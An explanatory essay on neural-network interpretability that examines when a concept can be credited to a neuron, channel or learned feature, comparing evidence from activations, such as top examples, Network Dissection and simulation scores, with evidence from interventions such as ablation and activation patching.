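# When Can a Concept Be Credited to Part of a Neural Network?

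## How a concept is credited to a unit

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a category or the next word, through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers by which each layer multiplies what it receives, until the outputs are good. Nobody specifies what each part of the network should do, so interpretability researchers try to work it out afterwards. They often conclude that a part represents a concept, for example that one neuron represents snow or another represents text in Korean. Most of these claims rest on two observations, that the part is active when the concept is present and that the inputs on which it is most active look alike. How well these observations support a claim depends on what "represents" means, and researchers use the word in at least two senses.

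### Units and activations

A unit is any part of a network whose activity on a given input is a single number, called its activation. The simplest example is a neuron, which multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Many image networks apply the same set of weights at every position in the image, which produces a grid of numbers called a channel. A channel can be treated as a unit by using its largest or average value as its activation.

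A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. If the neurons in a layer have activations x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and the direction has weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, then the direction's activation is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. A single neuron is the direction with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on all the others. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) count anything that yields one number per input as a unit, including neurons, channels, directions and the learned features described below. They exclude attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, because a head outputs a list of numbers. In a language model, a unit has a separate activation at each token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers either work token by token or take the highest activation in the passage.

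### Writing the label

Suppose a network sorts photographs into a thousand categories, and a researcher wants to know what neuron 212 in one of its later layers does. The usual procedure starts with a probe dataset, which is a set of inputs on which to record the neuron's activation. She uses 50,000 photographs that were not part of the training data. She runs them through the network and looks at the top-activating examples, the twenty photographs that produce the highest activations in neuron 212. Eighteen of them contain snow, including photographs of ski slopes, a cabin, a husky and a car park. The other two show a white beach and a salt flat. She labels the neuron "snow".

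A language model can do all of this in place of a person. One project had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) later audited a sample of the labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe inspecting top examples as the simplest way to form an idea of what activates a component. By their account, the researcher should treat "snow" as only a hypothesis at this point.

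Her eighteen out of twenty is the share of strongly activating photographs that contain snow. Oikarinen and colleagues treat a label as a prediction of when the unit will be active, which makes this share the label's recall, the fraction of the unit's active cases that the label covers. Precision is the fraction of cases fitting the label on which the unit is active. Their example has six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron active only on the dogs and the cat.

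| Label | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

Recall alone cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal", because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. The same problem arises with neuron 212. "White ground" covers the beach and the salt flat as well as the snow, so it scores twenty by the researcher's count, while "snow" scores eighteen.

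### Response and use

Once she has settled on a label, the sentence "neuron 212 represents snow" can still make two different claims.

The response claim is that the unit is active when the concept is present and inactive otherwise. For snow, this means the activation a(x) exceeds a fixed threshold t exactly when the input x contains snow. Real units produce some misses and false alarms, so in practice the claim comes with error rates or a measure of selectivity, which is how much more strongly the unit responds to one class or concept than to others.

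The use claim is that the network relies on the unit as its signal for that concept to produce its output. If this is true, later layers use a high value of neuron 212 as evidence of snow and raise the scores for "ski slope" and "snowplough".

Huang and colleagues base their audit on this distinction between what a unit encodes and what the model uses. To test what a neuron encodes, they check whether it is active on all the strings that fit its label and on no others. To test whether the model uses the neuron, they need a task that depends on the concept. For example, a language model that reads "The year after 2023 is" should continue with 2024. If a neuron labelled "years" carries the year to the output, then setting it to the value it has when the prompt contains a different year should change the answer to the year after that one.

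Activations can establish the response claim without settling the use claim. Suppose two copies of the photograph network are identical up to and including neuron 212's layer. In copy A, the neuron's outgoing connections raise the scores for snowy categories. In copy B, those connections all have weight zero, and the later layers get their evidence of snow from other neurons. Neuron 212 has the same activation in both copies on every photograph, so the researcher would get the same 50,000 numbers and the same twenty photographs from either copy, and testing more photographs would not reveal a difference. The same response claims are therefore true of both copies, but the use claim is true only of copy A.

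In a third copy, the neuron does affect the output, but only because later layers use it as a measure of glare and correct for it. Removing the neuron changes the network's answers for reasons unrelated to snow. The use claim therefore requires more than an effect on the output; it requires the effect that a snow signal would have. Reading the outgoing weights would expose copy B immediately, but in a deep network a neuron affects the output through many later layers, so the weights seldom settle the question so easily. An intervention tests the claim directly by setting the activation by hand and observing how the output changes. An ablation is an intervention that removes the unit's contribution entirely.

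Something close to copy B is a familiar possibility in the wider study of representation, though it may seem contrived for training to leave a good snow detector idle. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) surveys how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "represent", and finds three conceptions. On the loosest, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. A stricter one requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals, or in a form that later stages could readily read, or both. The strictest requires the system to actually use the information. The signal leaving the retina, for instance, contains enough information to identify an object, but not in a usable form, because identifying the object takes a good deal of further processing. By contrast, an image network trained only to name objects can hold easily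 readable information about an object's pose, which the naming task does not require.

Baker and colleagues decline to rank these conceptions, arguing that they serve different kinds of research. That seems right, provided researchers keep to the conception their evidence supports. They also observe that neuroscientists who show only that a cell's activity correlates with a stimulus often call that activity a "representation", which suggests that later brain areas use it. The loosest conception also allows a cell to represent several things at once. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a piece of texture, so on that conception it represents all three.

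Some philosophers include use in the definition of representation. One of Harding's criteria for representation in language models, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), is that the system uses the information to perform a particular task. The paper is sympathetic to a condition of roughly this kind, but it objects to tying attributions to one task, because this makes them less general and so less useful as explanations.

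Interpretability researchers generally want both claims to hold. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) would credit a neuron with the concept of blue if its activation is high on the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and if manipulating it also moves the model's output towards or away from blue things. Sharkey and colleagues likewise separate what makes a component active from what its activity causes, and prefer a description that covers both. Researchers therefore disagree less about what a full account would contain than about how much of it they need before crediting a unit with a concept.

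A trait claim goes beyond response and use by linking a unit to a disposition of the whole model, such as deceptiveness or a persona, rather than to a topic in its input. For example, a unit may be active on stories about liars and make the model write about lying when an experimenter turns it up. The response and use claims may then both hold for the concept of lying, even if the model itself is honest. To credit the unit with the model's own deceptiveness, a researcher would have to connect it to what the model does when it deceives someone and show that the connection holds across situations.

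### Polysemantic units, superposition and sparse autoencoders

So far each unit has had one label, but some units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts that seem unrelated. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, they found a neuron that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The definition includes "seem" because whether two concepts are unrelated is a human judgement. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires that intervening on the neuron affect behaviour connected with both concepts.

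Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Each concept has its own direction, and the directions are not quite perpendicular. For example, the activations of two neurons are the coordinates of a point in a plane, which has room for only two perpendicular directions but can hold three at 120 degrees to one another. A concept present at strength 1 then gives a reading of 1 along its own direction and −½ along each of the others, and a function that replaces negative values with zero removes the error. When two concepts occur together, each reads at only half strength, so the scheme works best for sparse concepts, meaning those absent from most inputs. Layers with thousands of neurons have room for far more directions that are nearly perpendicular. Under superposition, each neuron helps represent many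 concepts and would look polysemantic, but whether this is why real neurons are polysemantic is still disputed.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features from a large set. Write x for the list of activations in the layer. The autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where b is a fixed offset, each dᵢ is a direction over the neurons, and each fᵢ is a number, zero or greater, that states how active feature i is on this input. Training penalises two things at once: the squared difference between x and its approximation, and the sum of the fᵢ. The second penalty pushes most of the fᵢ to zero, so only a few features are active at a time. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model, using 8 billion recorded activation vectors,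 and learned sets of between 512 and 131,072 features.

A feature in this sense is a unit like any other. It has an activation on every input but no label, so somebody still has to look at its top examples and write one. Training also doesn't take into account how the features affect the model's output, so what a feature responds to and how the model uses it are separate questions here too. Bricken and colleagues ask for both a description of when the feature is active and downstream effects consistent with that description.

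### Selective cells and the cat neuron

The habit of looking for concepts in single units comes from neuroscience. According to the magazine Nautilus, Jerry Lettvin of MIT imagined "grandmother cells" in the late 1960s. The term came to mean neurons that each respond to one specific person or thing. The best-known evidence for anything like them came decades later, in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005). The researchers worked with eight epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could locate the source of their seizures. They showed each patient about 94 pictures, noted which ones set off a response, and then showed three to eight different pictures of each of those people or things.

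They recorded 993 units. Here a unit is a single cell or a small cluster of cells that the electrode could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to varied pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. To be counted among the 51, a unit had to pick out those pictures better than it picked out any of 99 randomly chosen sets. Out of 87 pictures, one unit fired for all seven of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, but not for those of her with Brad Pitt. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.

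Quian Quiroga later named such neurons "concept cells", but he and his colleagues were more cautious in the original study. They pointed out that some units responded to two different people, and that they had tried only a tiny fraction of possible pictures. They also argued that finding any effective picture in a session of about half an hour suggests that each cell responds to others.

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, were inspired by the grandmother neuron. They trained a network with a billion connections on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos, then searched it for neurons that could tell cat faces from other images. For each neuron, they tried 20 thresholds and kept the most accurate. The best neuron, the "cat neuron", classified about 75% of the test images correctly. Always answering "no cat"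 would have scored 64.8%, and the best neuron in the same network before training, with random weights, scored 66.0%. Le and colleagues displayed the images that activated the cat neuron most and concluded that the network had learned the concept of cat faces. As in the recordings from patients, they tested how the neuron responded but did not change its value to see how the rest of the network changed.

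### Four views of the evidence

Researchers disagree about what evidence justifies labeling a unit "snow". Some hold that activation evidence can be enough if a researcher records the unit on varied inputs, including those that activate it weakly, and counts its misses and false alarms. Others require intervention, because networks with identical activations can use them differently. Still others require comparison with null models, which are systems that certainly lack the claimed mechanism, such as a network with random weights. If the same analysis produces equally convincing labels for a null model, the labels are poor evidence that training produced such a mechanism.

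The remaining view is that single units are the wrong place to look for a concept. Huang and colleagues suspect that the important structure is distributed over many neurons, and Sharkey and colleagues doubt that neurons, attention heads or layers are the natural divisions of a network. If they are right, even the strictest test of neuron 212 could examine only a fragment of whatever represents snow in the network.

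## The case for reading meaning from what activates a unit

The label "snow" rests on twenty photographs, or 0.04% of the 50,000 that the researcher ran through her network. Few people would defend the label on that basis alone. The serious case for activation evidence is that it becomes good when a researcher gathers far more of it, on many kinds of input, including ones that barely activate the unit. She also has to count the label's failures as well as its successes, and check whether methods that could go wrong in different ways agree. This view mainly concerns the response claim, though some of the best work supporting it also examines the network's weights and so provides evidence about use.

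### Network Dissection

Choosing a word for a set of pictures leaves a lot to the person choosing. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced that judgement with a measurement. They merged five image collections into a probe dataset called Broden, whose labels state where in each image a concept appears, in most cases down to the pixel. The concepts include 584 objects, 468 scenes and 234 parts of objects, along with some materials, textures and colours. The method then measures how well each channel of an image network picks out the pixels that belong to each concept:

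1. Run every image through the network and record the channel's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold T that only 0.5% of those activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of its image and mark the pixels where the value reaches T. The marked pixels are the unit's mask, M(x), for image x.
4. Take the concept's mask, L(x), which contains the pixels labelled with that concept, and compute the intersection over union (IoU) of the two masks across the dataset:

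IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The top of the fraction is the number of pixels in both masks, and the bottom is the number in at least one of them. Suppose neuron 212 is a channel, the probe dataset has 10 million pixels, and the channel's mask covers 50,000 of them.

| | Snow | White |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels showing the concept | 120,000 | 900,000 |
| Of these, pixels in the unit's mask | 30,000 | 45,000 |
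| Pixels in at least one mask | 140,000 | 905,000 |
| IoU | 0.21 | 0.05 |

"White" covers 90% of the unit's mask and "snow" only 60%, so "white" would rank higher on a simple count of hits, as "white ground" did among the top photographs. "Snow" has the higher IoU because the 855,000 white pixels where the unit is not strongly active lower the IoU of "white".

Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04, and if several concepts qualify, they keep the one with the highest IoU. A mask that covers so little of the dataset cannot score very high, so the cut-off is less lenient than it sounds. Even if all 50,000 pixels in the example fell on snow, the IoU would be only 0.42. Other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

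Bau and colleagues tested a version of the worry that, with over a thousand concepts to choose from, one will fit almost any unit. They used AlexNet, an image network that they had trained to recognise places, and replaced the 256 channels of its last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixing was a rotation that loses no information, so later layers could undo it and give the same answers. The mixtures matched 80% fewer concepts than the original channels did, whereas they should have matched about as many if concepts turned up in every direction. The labels therefore reflect something particular to the channels that training produced. This doesn't show that the network needs its concepts arranged that way, since the rotated version classifies places equally well.

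The list of concepts limits how accurate the labels can be. For one AlexNet unit, the method chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Bau and colleagues also asked paid raters whether labels fitted the image patches that most activated each unit. Among units that people could interpret, the raters accepted 71% of the method's labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, where Broden's colours and textures were often too limited to describe what a unit responds to, they accepted 37% of the method's labels and 82% of those written by people.

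### Explain, simulate and score

A fixed list of concepts is more limiting for text, where a neuron might respond to anything from a suffix to a tone. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) let GPT-4 write its own labels, then tested how well each neuron's activations could be predicted from its label. They applied the method to GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons of the kind they studied, 6,400 in each of its 48 layers.

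They ran 60,000 random passages of 64 tokens through the model, according to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, and picked the five passages with the highest activations for each neuron. GPT-4 received these passages, with the activations rescaled to run from 0 to 10, and wrote a short label. GPT-4 then acted as a simulator. Given only the label and some new passages, it predicted the neuron's activation at every token. The label's score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations a and the simulated activations s:

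r = cov(a, s) / (σₐ σₛ)

Here cov is the covariance, which measures how much the two rise and fall together, and σₐ and σₛ are their standard deviations. A score of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship. If the real activations on six tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 and 4, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0, the score is 0.88. The score is high even though the simulator missed one of the two active tokens, because correlation gives most weight to the largest values.

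Bills and colleagues also had a more direct measure, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out in their course notes. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the model runs, and compares the damage with what happens if the neuron is simply held at its average value, μ:

ablation score = 1 − E[D(output with simulated activations, normal output)] / E[D(output with μ, normal output)]

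D is a distance between two sets of next-token probabilities, and E is the average over texts. A score of 1 means that replacing the neuron's activations with the simulated ones doesn't change the output. This score took too much compute to use widely, but Bills and colleagues found that correlation was a reasonable substitute.

In a summary with the same title, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of labels scored badly. Over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had labels that scored at least 0.8. Lee and colleagues, who used a weaker simulator, found an average of about 0.12 for randomly chosen neurons. Scores fell in later layers and in larger models. Bills and colleagues then searched for directions, rather than neurons, that the simulator could predict well. In layer 10, the directions they found averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Because they searched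 for high-scoring directions, that gap overstates the difference, but it suggests that the neurons' low scores were partly due to the choice of unit.

In one respect the poor scores count in the method's favour. GPT-4 wrote a label for every neuron, and the scores revealed that most of these labels predicted the neuron's activity badly. Someone with only the labels and the top passages would have had little sign of this.

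OpenAI listed the method's limits at the time. A short label cannot capture a neuron that responds to many things, or to something people have no word for. A high score might not hold up on unfamiliar kinds of text, because the labels were "simply describing a correlation". The labels also left out how a neuron affects the rest of the model. A neuron active on full stops, for example, might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences, and the label "full stops" would score equally well in either case. Huang and colleagues later audited both the accuracy of the labels and their relevance to the model's behaviour.

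### A feature tested across its whole range

Bricken and colleagues tested a few of their sparse autoencoder features much more closely. One of them appeared to respond to Arabic script, which makes a convenient test case because a computer can recognise it. Its characters occupy known blocks of Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. For each token they estimated

log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

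where s is the token's text. The result is positive when s is more likely in Arabic script than in the dataset as a whole. They could therefore check the feature against the concept on millions of tokens without anyone judging them by eye.

Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The share rose with the activation, from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where its activation was above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the share of Arabic script in the training data, so the weakest activations still carry a good deal of information about whether a token is Arabic script.

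These figures measure specificity, or how often the concept is present when the feature is active. Sensitivity, or how often the feature is active when the concept is present, was lower. The feature missed the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", in several examples, and when the model split a character into two tokens, the feature was usually active only on the second. Several other features responded to the Arabic script it missed. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature and the Arabic-script measure was 0.74, so the feature responds to much, but not all, of the Arabic script in the data.

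Bricken and colleagues also tested the feature's effect on the model's output and found that removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they trained a second model from a different random start and gave it its own sparse autoencoder, they found a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the original's. They would not have found the original feature by looking at single neurons, because even the neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of other languages.

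They chose this feature partly because the concept was easy to define, and the same approach gave less clear results elsewhere. A feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, had a correlation of only 0.38 with their measure of base64 text. They blame the measure, which also counted strings in a different code that has its own feature. That is plausible, but it means one can't tell from a low score alone whether the unit is a poor match for the concept or the concept is poorly defined.

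### Curve detectors

The fullest case for any group of neurons concerns curves. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied a family of neurons in an early layer of Inception v1, each of which seems to detect curved lines and edges at one orientation. They offered seven arguments that this is what the neurons do:

- When they adjusted an image by computer to make one of the neurons as active as possible, the image reliably turned into curves.
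- The photographs that activate a neuron strongly contain curves at the expected orientation. Those that activate it moderately tend to contain flawed or tilted ones.
- The neurons respond to artificial curves with varied backgrounds and degrees of curvature, provided the orientation is about right. They do not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
- As a photograph of a curve rotates, one neuron gradually falls silent and the neuron for the next orientation becomes active. Together the family covers the full circle.
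- The weights leading into the neurons form a recognisable method for detecting curves, which combines lines and simpler curves from earlier layers.
- The weights leading out go to neurons for shapes that contain curves, such as circles and spirals, and those neurons use the signal in the way one would expect.
- Olah and colleagues wrote a set of weights by hand, following the method that they had read from the network, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

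In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) later compared the handmade neurons with the real ones on artificial curves and found that the two responded similarly across a range of sizes and orientations.

Agreement between these arguments matters because each makes up for a weakness in another. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) points out that many of the photographs that most activate one of the neurons show clocks. "Clock" would be a reasonable label from the photographs alone, but it would not explain why a plain drawn arc, with no dial or hands, can push the neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Drawings alone are not enough either, since a neuron that responds to them might also respond to something quite different in ordinary photographs. The outgoing weights are needed to show when the network ignores a curve detector, as it does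 neuron 212 in copy B, because neither photographs nor drawings would reveal this.

Suppose that a correct label passes a given test 90% of the time and a wrong one passes 30% of the time. Passing the test then multiplies the odds that the label is correct by 3. Passing three such tests multiplies them by 27, as long as a wrong label's chance of passing one does not depend on whether it passed the others. If all three tests use the same photographs, a wrong label that passes one will probably pass the rest, so the three together may provide little more evidence than one. Olah and colleagues have fewer than seven independent arguments, because the handmade neurons follow from their reading of the incoming weights. But drawings, photographs and weights are different enough that a single mistake would not easily explain the evidence from all three.

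*Curve Detectors* also examined one neuron's weak activations. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images, drawn from every level of activation, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images. He did this by hand, without seeing the activations. Strong activations matched curves well but were rare. The neuron was active in 11% of cases, usually weakly, and in many of the weak cases Cammarata had noticed no curve. When the team weighted cases by activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total.

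That figure is less impressive than the top photographs suggest. The team looked again at the unexplained images with a tool that highlights what excited the neuron, and found faint curves in many of them. They may well be right that the neuron detected curves that a person missed. But finding a curve is weaker evidence when the person looking already knows that the neuron was active.

Olah and colleagues accept that the neurons might occasionally respond to something else and that many of the smaller incoming weights are unexplained. They conclude that curves activate these neurons and that any other cause is rare or weak. They argue that this evidence meets the standards of neuroscience, where drawn stimuli and rotation tests have long been routine. Researchers can also use the same methods to reject a label. For the Inception v1 neuron that responds to cats and cars, the computer-adjusted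 images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars, which share no property that might justify a single label.

### Labels as hypotheses

Those who rely on activations concede that looking only at the top examples is not enough. Bricken and colleagues note that many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to one thing until someone examines their weaker activations. When they compared features with neurons, they therefore divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and had a colleague rate examples from each, without knowing which units were features and which were neurons. The median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, on a scale where anything above 8 was fairly clear.

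They also concede that a label is a hypothesis that needs testing on inputs not used to derive it. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, tested labels for 64 neurons in a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene. They derived each neuron's label by contrasting images that activated it strongly with images that hardly activated it, then searched the web for new pictures of what the label named. Of the 64 neurons, 32 responded to at least 80% of their new pictures. A statistical test on a further set of pictures confirmed that 29 of those 32 responded more to their own concept than to the other neurons' concepts.

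Half the labels therefore failed at the first step, and even labels that passed both steps could be doubtful. The "crosswalk" neuron had a median activation of 3.20 on crosswalks and 0 on other pictures, which is close to the ideal. The "fence" neuron also passed, with medians of 3.07 on fences and 1.61 on everything else, so it is often active when there is no fence. Six of the 32 neurons received the same label, "snowy mountain", so calling any one of them the network's snow neuron would overlook the other five.

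### The methods in 2025 and 2026

Network Dissection is still used, though on different units and networks. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) applies it to learned directions instead of channels and keeps the 0.04 cut-off. In one network, ResNet18, 407 directions qualify as detectors, covering 269 concepts.

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reruns Network Dissection and a successor, CLIP-Dissect, on resampled probe datasets to see whether the labels stay the same. CLIP-Dissect replaces hand-drawn masks with a model that matches images with words. Its label for one neuron was "python" with 100 probe images, "sculpture" with 1,000, "reptiles" with 10,000 and "python" again with 50,000. A score for any one of those labels would not have shown how easily the label could change.

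For language models, the approach of Bills and colleagues has become the usual one, now applied to sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes explaining and simulating as the typical way to label a feature, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses the simulation score as one of four measures of a label's quality. The latter also finds that the scores vary mostly with pipeline choices, so comparing scores from different projects is risky.

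Many researchers now prefer simpler tests than simulation. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) point out that a feature is inactive on almost all text, so a good label should above all separate the passages that activate it from those that don't. In their "detection" test, a language model reads the label and decides whether a whole passage would activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it decides whether the feature is active on the words highlighted in a passage. Both tests need far less computation than simulation. Fuzzing scores also agreed best with human ratings of the labels, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

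Paulo and colleagues drew their test passages evenly from ten levels of activation and added an equal number of passages on which the feature was inactive. Labels written from top examples alone were precise but missed many of the weaker activations. Labels written from the whole range covered more, though some were too vague to be useful. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses both kinds of example, with up to ten from the top and five from each quarter of the range. Its tests include deliberately difficult passages, on which the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active. Work on images has also moved beyond top examples. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) has three people rate each of 180 inputs per neuron, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that IoU and correlation pass basic checks that scores from top examples fail.

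Even with careful sampling, a score may not depend on the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines stored fuzzing tests for 500 features on Neuronpedia, a public website that collects features and their labels. In 91.3% of the passages that activated a feature, the software had cropped the text so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is highlighted averaged 97.9% accuracy across the correct and incorrect cases. The language models that read the labels scored 83.8%.

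OpenAI's simulation data has a similar flaw, because it lists each neuron's top passages first. A rule that predicts activity only on the first five passages reached a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. Shuffling the labels, so that each unit is scored with a label written for another, can reveal such shortcuts. In one test on 49 features, shuffling reduced a scorer's correlation from 0.331 to 0.013, which is good evidence that it had been using the labels.

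## The case for requiring intervention

Activation tests cannot distinguish copy A of the photograph network, which uses neuron 212, from copy B, which does not. Some researchers conclude that activations alone cannot support a claim about representation. In their view, a unit represents snow only if changing the unit changes how the network responds to snow.

### Two units that track snow equally well

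Suppose a network has two units, with activations a₁ and a₂. Both equal 1 when a photograph contains snow and 0 when it does not. The network's score for "ski slope" is

y = 2a₁ + 0a₂

Both units have perfect precision and recall for the label "snow". Both also have a correlation of 1 with the output, which is 2 on snowy photographs and 0 on all others. A researcher with only these records could not work out the formula, because any two weights that add up to 2 would fit every photograph.

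The researcher can distinguish the units by setting each one by hand. On a snowy photograph, setting a₁ to 0 lowers the score from 2 to 0, while setting a₂ to 0 leaves it at 2. The response claim is true of both units, but the use claim is true only of a₁.

### Ways to change a unit

Researchers have several ways to intervene on a unit. In the table, a(x) is the unit's activation on input x, and y(x; a ← c) is the network's output on x when the unit is held at c.

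| Intervention | Procedure | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Compare y(x) with y(x; a ← 0) or y(x; a ← μ), where μ is the unit's average activation | Whether the output needs the unit |
| Activation patching | Record a(s) on a source input s, then compute y(b; a ← a(s)) on another input b | Whether the unit is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, depending on which input is the source |
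| Interchange intervention | Patch in the same way, then check whether the output is the one the label predicts | Whether the unit carries the concept's value to the output |
| Steering | Replace the layer's activations h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength | Whether a push in that direction is enough to change the output |

The choice between zero and the average matters in an ablation. If a tenth of the photographs contain snow, μ is 0.1 for the first unit. Setting a₁ to μ lowers the score on snowy photographs from 2 to 0.2 and raises it on the others from 0 to 0.2. Setting a₁ to 0 does not change the score on the others. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average, because an activation of zero has no special meaning.

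They prefer patching to either, because it lets the researcher choose what to change. Suppose a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Ablating a component could disrupt this answer whether the component carries the landmark, the language of the prompt or the fact that the sentence is about a location. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps the rest the same, while patching from an Italian version of the original prompt changes the language.

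The direction of the patch also affects what it tests. Copying an activation from the altered prompt into the normal run tests whether the original activation is necessary for the answer. Copying from the normal run into the altered one tests whether the original activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Suppose a network answers "ski slope" if either of two snow units is active. Each unit is sufficient, but neither is necessary because the other is enough. If the network instead requires both units, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. A unit with a real role can therefore fail one of the tests, which is a practical problem in networks with backup pathways.

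A unit can also pass the sufficiency test without doing much of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Copying the neuron's normal value into a run on random words is enough to restore "Prize", because that value was computed from the head's output.

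Heimersheim and Nanda treat "interchange intervention" as another name for patching, and the operation is the same. The difference in the table is that the researcher predicts the new output in advance. Huang and colleagues write the prediction as

τ(M with a ← z, run on b) = τ(M run on s)

where M is the model, z is the unit's value on s, and τ picks out the behaviour under test. In their test of a "years" neuron, for example, a value copied from a prompt about 1998 should turn the answer 2024 into 1999. Many kinds of damage could stop the model from answering 2024, but few would make it answer 1999.

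Steering is a cruder test of sufficiency. In the toy case, adding 1 to a₁ on a photograph of a beach raises the score from 0 to 2, as if the beach had snow on it, while adding 1 to a₂ leaves the score unchanged.

An effect on the right output is still weak evidence if the intervention affects everything else too. Barez and colleagues therefore propose measuring specificity by dividing the effect on the target behaviour by the total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. If ablating a unit lowers accuracy by 30 points on snowy scenes and by 10 points in total on the controls, its specificity is 30/40, or 0.75. They also recommend ablating the same number of randomly chosen components for comparison.

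### Information, use and misrepresentation

Philosophers of cognitive science have their own reasons for requiring more than a correlation before they call something a representation. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns three conditions that many of them accept into three tests for language models. The tests apply to whole lists of activations, but the reasoning also applies to single units.

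The first condition is that the activations carry information about the property. To test this, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, and measures its average error (cross-entropy) on new inputs. This error sets a minimum on how much information the activations carry. If half the photographs contain snow, knowing whether a photograph does provides 1 bit of information, so a probe with an average error of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about snow.

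The condition of use requires an intervention. The researcher changes the activations so that probes predict the property with less confidence, while probes for other properties are nearly unaffected. If the network uses the information, its output should get worse "in an expected way". Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If removing information about singular and plural makes the two equally likely, that supports the use claim. If the model switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1% of the time, its output has changed but still reflects that the subject is singular. This requirement would rule out the copy of the photograph network that uses neuron 212 to correct for glare.

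The remaining condition is that the activations could misrepresent the property. In Harding's example, a language model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would change the activations until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, again without changing other properties. If the explanation is right, the model should then rate the sentence as more grammatical.

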